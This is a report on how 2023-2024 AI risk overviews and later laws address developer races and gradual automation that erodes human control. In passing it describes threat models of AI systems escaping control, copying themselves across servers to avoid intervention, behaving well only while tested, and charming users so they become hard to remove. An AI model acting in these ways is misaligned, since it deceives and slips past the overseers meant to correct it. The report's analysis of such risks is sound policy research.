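# Remedies for competitive pressure and gradual automation in the AI risk overviews of 2023 and 2024

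## The slow loss of control the overviews describe, and the remedies they list

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns sudden events, such as a terrorist designing a virus with AI's help or a system escaping its makers' control and seizing power. In 2023 and 2024 several groups of researchers also described a slower route to catastrophe, in which companies, agencies and armies hand one task after another to AI because their rivals do the same. No single step looks dangerous and nobody plans the result, but after enough years people can no longer run the institutions they depend on, or even understand what happens inside them. In this report, "slow failure" means this gradual loss of human control, which happens without a takeover or a single accident.

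The same researchers proposed remedies, from safety rules for AI companies to public ownership of the most powerful systems. Most of these are familiar from other industries, where they apply to a specific party, such as a careless manufacturer or a state that breaks a treaty. When control is lost slowly, it is hard to identify such a party, so it is unclear how much the remedies would help.

### Five overviews

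In March 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that automate human roles and gain power. Two more overviews followed in June. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted the harms that AI could do to whole societies by who, if anyone, would be accountable for them. They thought most earlier papers had looked only at a single AI system with the wrong goals. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote for a wide audience and divided the risks into malicious use, the AI race, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AI that escapes control.

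*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) is the shortest of the overviews and has the most authors. The 25 include leading computer scientists, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They circulated the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The last overview to appear was Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which reprints much of the June 2023 overview as an opening chapter and adds a long chapter on governance.

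Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote three of the five overviews and Stuart Russell signed two, so agreement among them counts for less than agreement among unconnected authors would. None of the five measures slow failure. Their arguments rest on past industrial disasters, game theory and short stories labeled as hypothetical.

### The developer race

Hendrycks and colleagues devote a chapter, "AI Race", to the effects of competition. The chapter combines two processes that need to be separated because different remedies apply to them. One is the developer race, in which competition among the few companies and states that build the most capable AI rewards cutting corners on safety.

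A company that tests its product for longer releases it later and loses customers to rivals that test less, so even managers who would rather take care hurry. The chapter's contemporary example is Microsoft. When the company launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting that day. Within weeks the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. A Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

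The older examples include Ford, which set out to design and build the Pinto in 25 months under pressure from imported cars, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, did too little testing of a new flight-control system and gave pilots too little training on it, and 346 people died in two crashes. At Bhopal in India, a subsidiary of Union Carbide cut maintenance and training as profits fell, and in 1984 a gas leak killed thousands. These cases are decent evidence that competition reduces safety. They are weaker evidence about slow failure, since each ended in accidents that could be dated and traced to a particular company, and Ford's also led to a jury verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge, in a later chapter, that disasters happen without much competition, citing Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

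Between states, the stakes are higher and the pressure to automate is harder to resist. Suppose military leaders estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, possibly causing human extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If they see the war as a fight for survival, they may well accept the 10 percent risk. Their opponents make the same calculation, so both sides automate, neither gains much of an advantage, and everyone faces the added danger. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all. Carbon emissions are the usual example.

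Good intentions do not exempt a developer from competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it would not need to earn a return, but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to match its rivals' funding. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later also concluded that it had to sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which it could not recover, the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to halt these races by agreement.

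### Adoption pressure and the autonomous economy

The other process, adoption pressure, is competition among the firms, agencies and armies that *use* AI. It involves far more parties, and it rewards replacing people. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while its competitors install industrial ones. Adoption pressure produces gradual automation, the step-by-step transfer of work and decisions from people to AI.

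Handing a single task to an AI can look sensible. In the March 2023 paper, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes targeted advertisements from detailed human instructions. Staff check the output carefully at first. They go months or years without correcting anything, so the company drops the checks to save money. After a year of good results, someone notices that it is quicker to tell the AI to produce a new campaign based on what worked before. To carry out such an open-ended instruction, the AI may need access to a bank account, authority over other AI systems, or the power to hire and fire.

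The "Autonomous Economy" story in the "AI Race" chapter describes a series of many such steps. It begins with people who let AI draft their emails. The AI does this faster and better than they did, so they give it more to do and supervise it less. Some companies then automate whole departments and gain a cost advantage, and the others follow because they expect to go out of business if they don't.

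Selection has already begun by this point. Natural selection needs only individuals that differ, traits that pass to the next generation, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build a variety of models, base new ones on the successful old ones, and sell more of what customers like. In the story, people copy the best performers and unintentionally copy their other traits too. For instance, systems that charm their users spread widely and become hard to remove.

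As AI makes more of the decisions, it deals more and more with other AI. Business speeds up until people cannot follow it. That is a reason to remove them from more decisions, which speeds business up further. Eventually the economy runs without human work.

By this point in the scenario, people have little reason to learn anything because machines do nearly everything better. They lose the ability to look after themselves and to govern themselves. They also lose social skills, because they don't have to compromise with AI companions as they do with friends. This loss of human skill and understanding from long dependence on AI is called enfeeblement. By then, nobody can practically reverse the process, and a campaign for AI rights has made it harder to switch off some of the systems.

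The story ends violently, with AI systems that have selfish traits pursuing their own goals to catastrophic effect. The evolutionary argument is needed for this ending but not for enfeeblement, since people could lose the ability to take over even from systems that behaved impeccably throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point elsewhere in the chapter, describing a gradual slide into dependence that leaves humanity no longer in effective control, even with the unemployed well provided for. Critch and Russell's parallel story, about automated companies that trade mainly with one another, also does not require hostile machines to begin.

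Bengio and colleagues also describe people gradually handing control to AI. They first consider AI with undesirable goals, which might win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. Then they add that AI "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". Once autonomous systems are faster and cheaper than staff, companies, governments and armies must either cut back on expensive human checks of the AI's decisions or lose to competitors who do. People could therefore lose control whatever goals the AI has. Better methods for giving AI the right goals would not remove this dilemma, and might sharpen it, since people hand work over more readily to a system they trust.

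The argument holds only if a human check costs a firm more than the mistakes it would catch. Where mistakes are expensive and visible, competition may well favour the firm that keeps its people. In the textbook's discussion of economic growth, Hendrycks gives several further reasons why automation could be slow or patchy. Inventors had a usable industrial dynamo in the 1870s, but electricity did not lift the American economy significantly until the early twentieth century. Laws may reserve medical or legal work for human professionals. Customers may prefer human nurses and teachers, much as spectators still watch human chess players decades after computers surpassed them. Earlier waves of automation also moved workers to new jobs, though Hendrycks replies that AI at human level would by definition be able to do the new jobs as well.

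The other points mostly concern pace. A slow transition does not by itself prevent a gradual loss of control, but it leaves more time to act. A lasting preference for human service would slow automation, at least in trades where customers will pay for it.

The developer race and adoption pressure reinforce each other, because users' spending on AI funds the next generation of models, but they are different problems. The race involves a few well-known organisations that sacrifice testing and caution to compete. Adoption pressure affects any employer, and it removes human judgement one job at a time. It would continue even if every leading developer stopped work tomorrow, because the models already on sale would still be cheaper than many employees.

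### What the overviews propose

The "AI Race" chapter ends with six suggestions: safety regulation, data documentation, meaningful human oversight of AI decisions, AI for cyberdefence, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI (systems people can use for many different tasks, such as large language models).

A seventh remedy, legal liability for developers, appears in a different chapter, on malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be liable for what their AI does, for example under strict liability, which requires a party to pay for harm it causes even if it wasn't careless. This is meant to address externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. A developer that expects to pay for damage will buy insurance and raise its prices, which brings the price of its service closer to its full cost to society. They use the same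 reasoning to argue for public control, which they think may become necessary because private companies may never properly account for the risks they create.

Bengio and colleagues add the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument by a developer that a system's risks are within set limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already write them. Safety cases shift the burden of proof from the government to the developer, who must show that the danger is acceptable. Critch and Russell make the most unusual proposal, which is to have institutions monitor the automated economy as a whole.

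In the table, a dash means that the overview gives the remedy no place among its main proposals.

| Remedy | Hendrycks, March 2023 | Critch and Russell, June 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Hendrycks, 2024 textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Approval on the model of aviation | Testing on the model of food and drugs; reports on computing use | Common safety standards for all developers | Rules that tighten as capabilities grow; safety cases; licences | Standards and binding regulation |
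| Human oversight of decisions | – | – | People confirm key decisions, above all nuclear launch | Limits on AI autonomy in key roles in society | – |
| International coordination | Treaties; cooperation among states and companies | Only as part of worldwide oversight | Agreements, standards and treaties, with verification | National bodies that can help broker agreements | Talks, standards and treaties; controls on computing hardware |
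| Public control | – | – | A joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory | – | Partial or full public ownership |
| Developer liability | – | – | Strict liability as one option | Liability for harm that developers could foresee and prevent | Liability, with insurance to cover large claims |
| Watching the whole automated economy | – | Institutions to oversee the "algorithmic economy" | – | – | In part: AI "watchdogs" that look for dangerous patterns in economic data |
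| Data documentation | – | – | Reports on the source and use of training data | Registration of data sets | – |
| AI for cyberdefence | Stronger defensive security | – | Detection of intruders and malicious programs | Research on defences against AI-enabled attacks | AI that finds and repairs flaws in code |
| Taxes and redistribution | – | – | – | – | Special taxes on AI |

Safety regulation is the one remedy that every overview plainly recommends, and each aims it mainly at AI developers. Human oversight most directly addresses the pressure to adopt AI, since it concerns what users hand over, but only two of the five overviews propose it as a rule. The bottom row is nearly empty. The "AI Race" chapter forecasts mass unemployment and enfeeblement but offers no remedy for lost work or lost skills.

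Two of the six suggestions have little bearing on slow failure. Data documentation would require companies to justify and report where their training data came from, what is in it, how they collected it and how they use and maintain it. Hendrycks and colleagues include it in the race chapter because they think the careless use of hateful or personal material contributes to the frantic pace of development. Documentation may well make developers more accountable, but it does not make a model any less able to replace a clerk.

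AI for cyberdefence uses machine learning to detect intruders, malicious programs and software that behaves abnormally. If this makes attacks succeed less often, it reduces one of the dangers of a military race. But as Hendrycks notes in the textbook, an AI that finds a flaw in a program can help to exploit it as easily as to repair it.

### Discrete actors, diffuse processes and four questions

Critch and Russell sort harms to society with a decision tree. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, further questions cover what the group expected and intended. If not, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when stock-trading programs from various companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars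 off the American market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards, and the damage was reversible.

A discrete actor is an identifiable company, state or person that can be named in a rule and sanctioned. A diffuse process is an outcome that many actors produce together and that none of them intends or controls. Hendrycks lists several examples from economics in the March 2023 paper. Each fisher gains by catching as much as possible, so the stock collapses even though no fisher wants it to. Households want homes, banks want mortgages, investors want securities backed by those mortgages, and together they cause a recession. Hendrycks concludes that good goals for each AI system would not guarantee a good result from all of them together, and the same is true of the firms that use them.

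The developer race is near the discrete end of this scale, since there are few developers and a government can contact all of them. Gradual automation is near the diffuse end, but law can sometimes regulate a diffuse process through the particular people whose actions make it up. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Small amounts slowly damage the mind, no diner can detect the lead in any one meal, and the harm to society comes from many meals. Regulators deal with it by testing foods and making shops keep legible records. That works because a laboratory can measure the lead in a single product. It is much less clear what a regulator would measure in a company that has just replaced its middle managers with AI.

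Whether a remedy can affect this slow loss of control depends on whom it binds, which act it forbids or discourages, what triggers it, and what happens to those who comply when others do not.

It matters whom a remedy binds because the parties that build AI are mostly not the parties that hand over control to it. A licence for developers, for example, does not apply to an insurer that replaces its claims staff with a model it has bought. The licence may change what the insurer can buy, but it does not change the insurer's reason for buying.

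The second question is which acts courts and regulators could address. It is hard to find an act in the "Autonomous Economy" story that anyone would think of banning. One person lets software write an email, and another stops checking advertisements that have been fine for a year. In Hendrycks's textbook version of the story, the transition comes from "an accumulation of small economic decisions". Most of the steps towards enfeeblement are neither large nor definite, unlike letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, which a rule can clearly forbid.

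The triggers for these remedies may not suit a gradual loss of control. Liability begins with an injury. The rules that Bengio and colleagues want would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Hendrycks and colleagues insist that regulators must not wait for a catastrophe, as aviation regulators often did. A slow failure may include no single disaster that prompts regulators to act. Its milestones, if it has any, lie in how much control people have handed over, which tests of a model's capabilities will not reveal. In Critch and Russell's story, automated companies turn from useful to harmful so gradually that people struggle to organise against them and later cannot stop them. A remedy for that kind of harm needs someone to keep measuring how much control people have handed over, and an agreed level at which to act.

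Because of the collective action problem, a remedy that only conscientious companies follow can drive them out of the market. In Critch and Russell's story, the companies that insist on human workers quickly fall behind on price. Countries face the same problem. Critch and Russell warn that rules adopted in only some places may move harmful algorithms elsewhere rather than stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue for regulation, since a company is more willing to develop a safety measure when its competitors have to meet the same standard.

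## Safety regulation of AI developers

Safety regulation means rules that a government sets and enforces on how companies build, test and release AI. The case for it is mostly about the race between developers.

### Why a common rule changes the race

Suppose two companies are each about to release a new model. A careful company finishes its safety tests before release, and a fast one skips some of them. If both are careful, they share the market and earn 6 each. If both are fast, they also share the market but pay for more accidents, and earn 4 each. If only one is fast, it reaches customers first and earns 8, while the careful company earns 2.

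| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| A is fast | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Company A does better by being fast whatever B does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if B is fast. B is in the same position, so both are fast and earn 4 each, although both would have earned 6 by being careful. Promising to be careful doesn't solve this, because a company that keeps its promise while the other breaks it earns only 2.

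If the government fines companies that skip the tests, an expected fine above 2 makes testing the better choice, because skipping the tests earns a company exactly 2 more whatever its rival does. With an expected fine of 2.5, a company that skips the tests nets 5.5 if its rival tests and 1.5 if its rival doesn't, compared with 6 and 2 if it tests properly. Both companies then test properly, neither pays the fine, and both earn more than they did without the law, so a company can sincerely ask for the law even if it would skip the tests without it.

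The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the violation. If the regulator detects one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 8 for the expected penalty to exceed 2. A fine that large is more than a company earns from cheating in the best case, and it would be hard to get a legislature to approve it.

A regulator that can refuse permission has an easier job because the company must submit its test results before it sells anything. If a blocked company earns nothing, and any gain to its rival is ignored, rushing against a careful rival becomes less profitable than being careful once the regulator catches more than a quarter of rushed models. Against a rival that also rushes, the regulator must catch more than half.

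The example assumes that customers don't punish the fast company themselves. If buyers can tell which product is safer and care about the difference, caution may be profitable without any law. The example also assumes that a regulator can tell a careful company from a fast one, which is harder with AI than with most products. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that regulation gives companies a reason to develop safety techniques but does not create the techniques itself.

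### Rules before the disaster

Hendrycks uses aviation as his model for AI regulation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of a new aircraft, and later changes to it, before the aircraft or the changes enter service. It updates its rules as it learns from accidents. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over the two decades before 2023.

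That record is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, since engines, navigation and pilot training were also improving. It also leaves out the two Boeing crashes, because both happened abroad on foreign airlines. The FAA had approved the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and in 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed conflicts of interest in this arrangement among the causes of the failure. Aviation is therefore an example of both the benefits of licensing and the danger of a regulator relying on the company it regulates.

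Aviation regulators also had crashes to learn from. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples that show why it is harder to write rules before the first catastrophe. People used lead in paint and petrol, and asbestos in buildings, long before they understood the damage. Doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects. Amateurs could consistently beat KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people do, once researchers had discovered a flaw in it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that expert testing is not enough and that companies should also release new systems slowly, so that flaws come to light before many people depend on them. In a race, no company wants to release its systems more slowly than its competitors, which is another reason for a common rule.

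They have two further conditions. The rules should favour companies with higher safety standards over those with more money and better lawyers. Regulators should also have their own staff and several sources of expertise, so that they don't depend on large AI companies to tell them what is dangerous.

### How licences, triggers and safety cases would work

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a regulator would do. They define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They say "could" because developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do. Some abilities appear unexpectedly during training, and others are discovered only after release.

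A released model is also hard to take back. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. For these reasons Anderljung and colleagues want oversight to start while a company is still developing the model.

Under their scheme the developer first assesses which dangerous things the model can do, and how reliably it does what its users intend. Outside experts then test it, with enough access and time to do the job properly. The results decide how the company may release it:

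- A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology needs no extra restrictions.
- An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new ideas, can go out under close monitoring, perhaps for a year.
- A model that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, needs strong safeguards, such as checks on who the customers are.
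- If the developer can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should keep the model locked away and consider deleting it.

The government could start enforcing these rules through voluntary certification, but Anderljung and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. A stronger option is an authority that can inspect companies and publicly name and fine those that break the rules. Such an authority mostly punishes violations after they happen, whereas a licence prevents them by requiring the company to get permission before it acts.

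The licence could cover release alone, as licences for medicines do, or development as well. The case for covering development is that a model can be stolen before release, or used inside the company without being sold. Some research activities already need a licence. In the United States, for example, flying an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, even for research. Anderljung and colleagues did not think the models of 2023 justified licensing. They reserved it for systems with evidence of large-scale danger that other rules could not handle.

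Bengio and colleagues were less patient. They worried mainly that if AI improves quickly, a legislature that starts writing rules when the danger appears will finish too late. They therefore want laws passed in advance, with requirements that take effect when AI reaches specified capabilities and relax if progress slows. To help governments know when AI has reached those capabilities, they propose measures including whistleblower protection, incident reporting, monitoring of supercomputer use, and on-site auditors who can examine and retrain the model.

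A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. The same model may do better with slightly different instructions or extra software, and a sufficiently advanced model might behave well only while people are testing it. A trigger that depends on test results therefore needs a large safety margin.

Safety cases partly address this problem by giving outsiders specific claims to try to refute. In a safety case for an AI that writes software, for example, the developer might claim that the system cannot copy itself to outside computers. The developer would list the ways the system could do so, describe the barrier against each, report its own attempts to break through, and estimate the damage if a barrier failed. A reviewer could then look for a route the developer had missed.

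Bengio and colleagues expect safety cases to be acceptable even to people who doubt that AI will become very dangerous, since it is easy to show that a weak system is safe. In their proposal, the government sets limits on risk, employs experts to review the safety cases, and holds developers liable if their claims turn out to be false. The government should also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt that development until protections exist.

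One reason given for putting the burden of proof on developers is that governments may not be able to build up enough expertise quickly. But reviewing a safety case takes much the same expertise, and a company with hundreds of researchers can write a longer argument than a small agency can check.

### What legislators have done

In the European Union, the AI Act (2024) requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *The Framework Newsletter 4.28.2026* (2026) notes that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable,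 the European Commission's power to fine began a year later.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies more on publicity. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, though they largely decide what it contains. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois followed, passing its own frontier safety bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

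Congress has been slower, and much of the debate there has been over whether a federal law should replace these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft was partly meant to make the rules more uniform by overriding state law. A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It would still have overridden some state rules for developers, but according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, states could have kept regulating how people deploy AI.

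In September the Senate also had a draft bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state laws. Two days later Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding minimum federal standards that states could exceed.

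By December that view had more support. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. They find that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

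| Law or bill | Which developers | Main duties | Sanctions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All suppliers, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the heavier tier | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Duties in force since August 2025 |
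| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework; reports on models and incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Published safety framework; incident reports | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
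| FRONTIER Act | In the July text, above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that grow with revenue and spending | Published framework; audits; incident reports | Power to block dangerous models | Bill, revised since July |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release, with independent evaluation | Refusal of approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Government-set standards; government evaluators inside companies | Power to block release; emergency halts | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

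These texts contain many of the ideas of 2023, but their requirements mostly depend on how much computing went into training a model, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements to depend on what the model can do. Computing is easy to count, and a company knows the figure before training ends. But it is an unreliable guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training efficiency grows 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

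The leading companies will probably stay above the computing threshold, since they use more computing each year, but the companies behind them may not. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it.

The July bill is also more permissive than a safety case, which has to show that risks stay within limits set by the government. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a sufficiently profitable or useful model could justify a larger risk. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

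The fines in force look small compared with the earlier example. If California detected one violation in four, a $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $250,000, which is less than five hours' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The European maximum of 3 percent is much larger, but at the same detection rate its expected cost is just under three days' revenue. Releasing a model a few weeks early could easily be worth more.

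This comparison leaves out bad publicity, repeated fines for repeated violations, and the Commission's power to take a model off the market. A company that could lose a whole product has far more reason to be careful than one that risks a few days' income, so the blocking powers in the three American bills could matter more than any fine. The bills are still proposals. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, the White House has acted without a new law, and a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

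### The charge of regulatory capture

Some of the pressure for these laws comes from the companies themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

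David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, since established companies in many industries have supported rules that their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom then worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, warned in 2023 that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent.

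But a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. In the example of the two developers, a penalty for skipping tests benefits both of them and the public. The rule would be a case of regulatory capture if it mainly kept new competitors out, or if the incumbents wrote it to suit themselves.

The evidence so far favours the bills' supporters on the question of new competitors. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a company became a "large" developer only after earning more than $50 million and spending at least $1 billion on AI development within three years. The heaviest duties began at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office presents these thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators the paperwork. A start-up that adapts an existing model would probably have no duties under the Act, and a company that can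 spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit. Amodei's waiting period would also delay the leading company most, which gives its rivals time to catch up.

The worry about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Under the July text, each developer would set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and then hire an auditor to check that it follows its own framework. For the largest companies, licensed verification organisations would make a further assessment, using benchmarks and methods that they propose and the government approves. The bill includes some protection, because these organisations must show that they are independent of the industry and can lose their licences if models they have verified turn out not to be adequately safe, unless they had reported the problem. Even so, the companies and their assessors would still make many of the technical judgements.

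In a related complaint, the letter from ARI and its allies asks that "the government, not AI companies" set the standards. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media as an example of what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. He welcomes the industry's suggestion of independent monitors inside AI companies, but wants a law requiring every company to have them.

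The risk of regulatory capture is a stronger argument against weak regulation than against strong regulation. The SAFE AI Act would reduce this risk by having government staff test the models, whereas the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations. The government would then have to recruit people whom the AI companies also want to hire. Anderljung and colleagues suggest ordinary precautions against capture, such as a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw, and regularly rotating staff between posts.

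### What these rules can do about gradual automation

Adoption pressure gives companies that buy AI a choice similar to the one developers face between careful and fast development. Suppose two insurers can each keep the staff who assess claims or automate the work. If both keep their staff, each earns 6. If only one automates, it cuts its prices and earns 8, and the other earns 2. If both automate, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, neither has many people left who understand the claims, and each earns 4.

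The payoffs are the same as before, so each insurer always gains 2 more by automating. A fine for skipping safety tests, however large, doesn't affect either insurer's choice, because the developer has done its tests and the regulator has approved the model. Both insurers are free to use it, and both automate. In reality, some of the cost falls on people outside the two firms, so the insurers might be content with the result, which would give them an even stronger reason to automate.

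Regulation could change the insurers' payoffs indirectly. If compliance made the AI expensive enough to cancel the advantage of 2 from automating, the insurers would keep their staff. The AI seems unlikely to stay that expensive for long, since a developer can spread the cost of testing over millions of users. Regulation could also increase the advantage of automating. Suppose that testing makes the model more reliable, and this adds 1 to what an insurer earns by automating. The advantage then rises to 3, and a larger penalty is needed to cancel it.

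The laws and bills described above apply to developers, and few developers are large enough to fall under the main requirements. They do not cover businesses that only use a model, although the EU Act has a separate rule on human oversight for certain high-risk uses. They forbid or penalize training or releasing a powerful model without the required tests, reports or approval. With one exception, discussed below, they do not stop an employer from replacing people with AI.

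Their definitions of harm also fit slow failure badly. California's law and the July FRONTIER text both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". If a thousand companies each dismiss a department over ten years, there is no single incident, and the lost skill is not property damage. The July bill also covers models that evade the control of a developer or user, but in a slow failure the users have given that control away.

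The EU's wider definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole", which a determined regulator might interpret to include a gradual loss of human control. The regulator would then have to hold each developer responsible for its customers' hiring decisions.

Anderljung and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough, and that regulators must also track how those capabilities interact with institutions and incentives. But they also propose to count a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do without the model. This test makes sense for weapons, because a model that repeats what is already in a library adds little danger. The same test would clear almost every new model if it were applied to automation, because each model lets employers automate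 only a little more than the last one did.

These laws give limited protection to a developer that complies when others do not, because every competitor above the threshold in the same market must meet the same standard. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies that sell in the EU. A rival that trains and sells its models elsewhere can still undercut a careful company. The laws do not protect an employer that keeps its staff while competitors automate.

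AI companies are employers too, and they are under pressure to let AI take over their own staff's research. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would apply to only one industry and one kind of work. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a related proposal from the office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop new models on their own. Both proposals are workable because there are few such companies and the task is specific.

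Regulators might be able to extend this approach through the developers. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of very capable AI in key roles in society, and Anderljung and colleagues list banning certain applications as one safeguard a developer might adopt. A licence could combine the two ideas by requiring a developer to refuse service to customers who let its model make certain decisions unsupervised, so that a handful of licences would affect thousands of users.

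The method would fail for models whose weights are public, because a company can run those on its own computers without asking anyone. A developer would also find it hard to know whether a customer's employees check the AI's work or simply click "approve". Someone would first have to choose which decisions a person must make, and testing a model's capabilities cannot settle that.

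## Human oversight of consequential decisions

A government that wants people to keep making certain decisions must choose which ones, and then check whether people really make them. Rules on human oversight try to do both. They can bind the insurer, hospital or army that uses AI as well as the company that built it.

### What the overviews ask for

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI should not make important decisions on its own. Nobody can reliably tell from a system's inner workings why it gave an answer, and a system that usually gives reasonable answers may still not be highly reliable. They want a person to confirm key decisions so that irreversible ones are at least double-checked. They expect competition to erode this practice, so they also want companies and states to coordinate on keeping it.

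Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. He was right; the system had malfunctioned. Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI in control might have started a nuclear war that day. They want every nuclear-armed country to state, at home and abroad, that a human must always decide whether to launch.

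Bengio and colleagues are concerned with whole roles as well as single decisions. They want to limit AI's autonomy in "key societal roles" until adequate protections are ready, but they don't list the roles.

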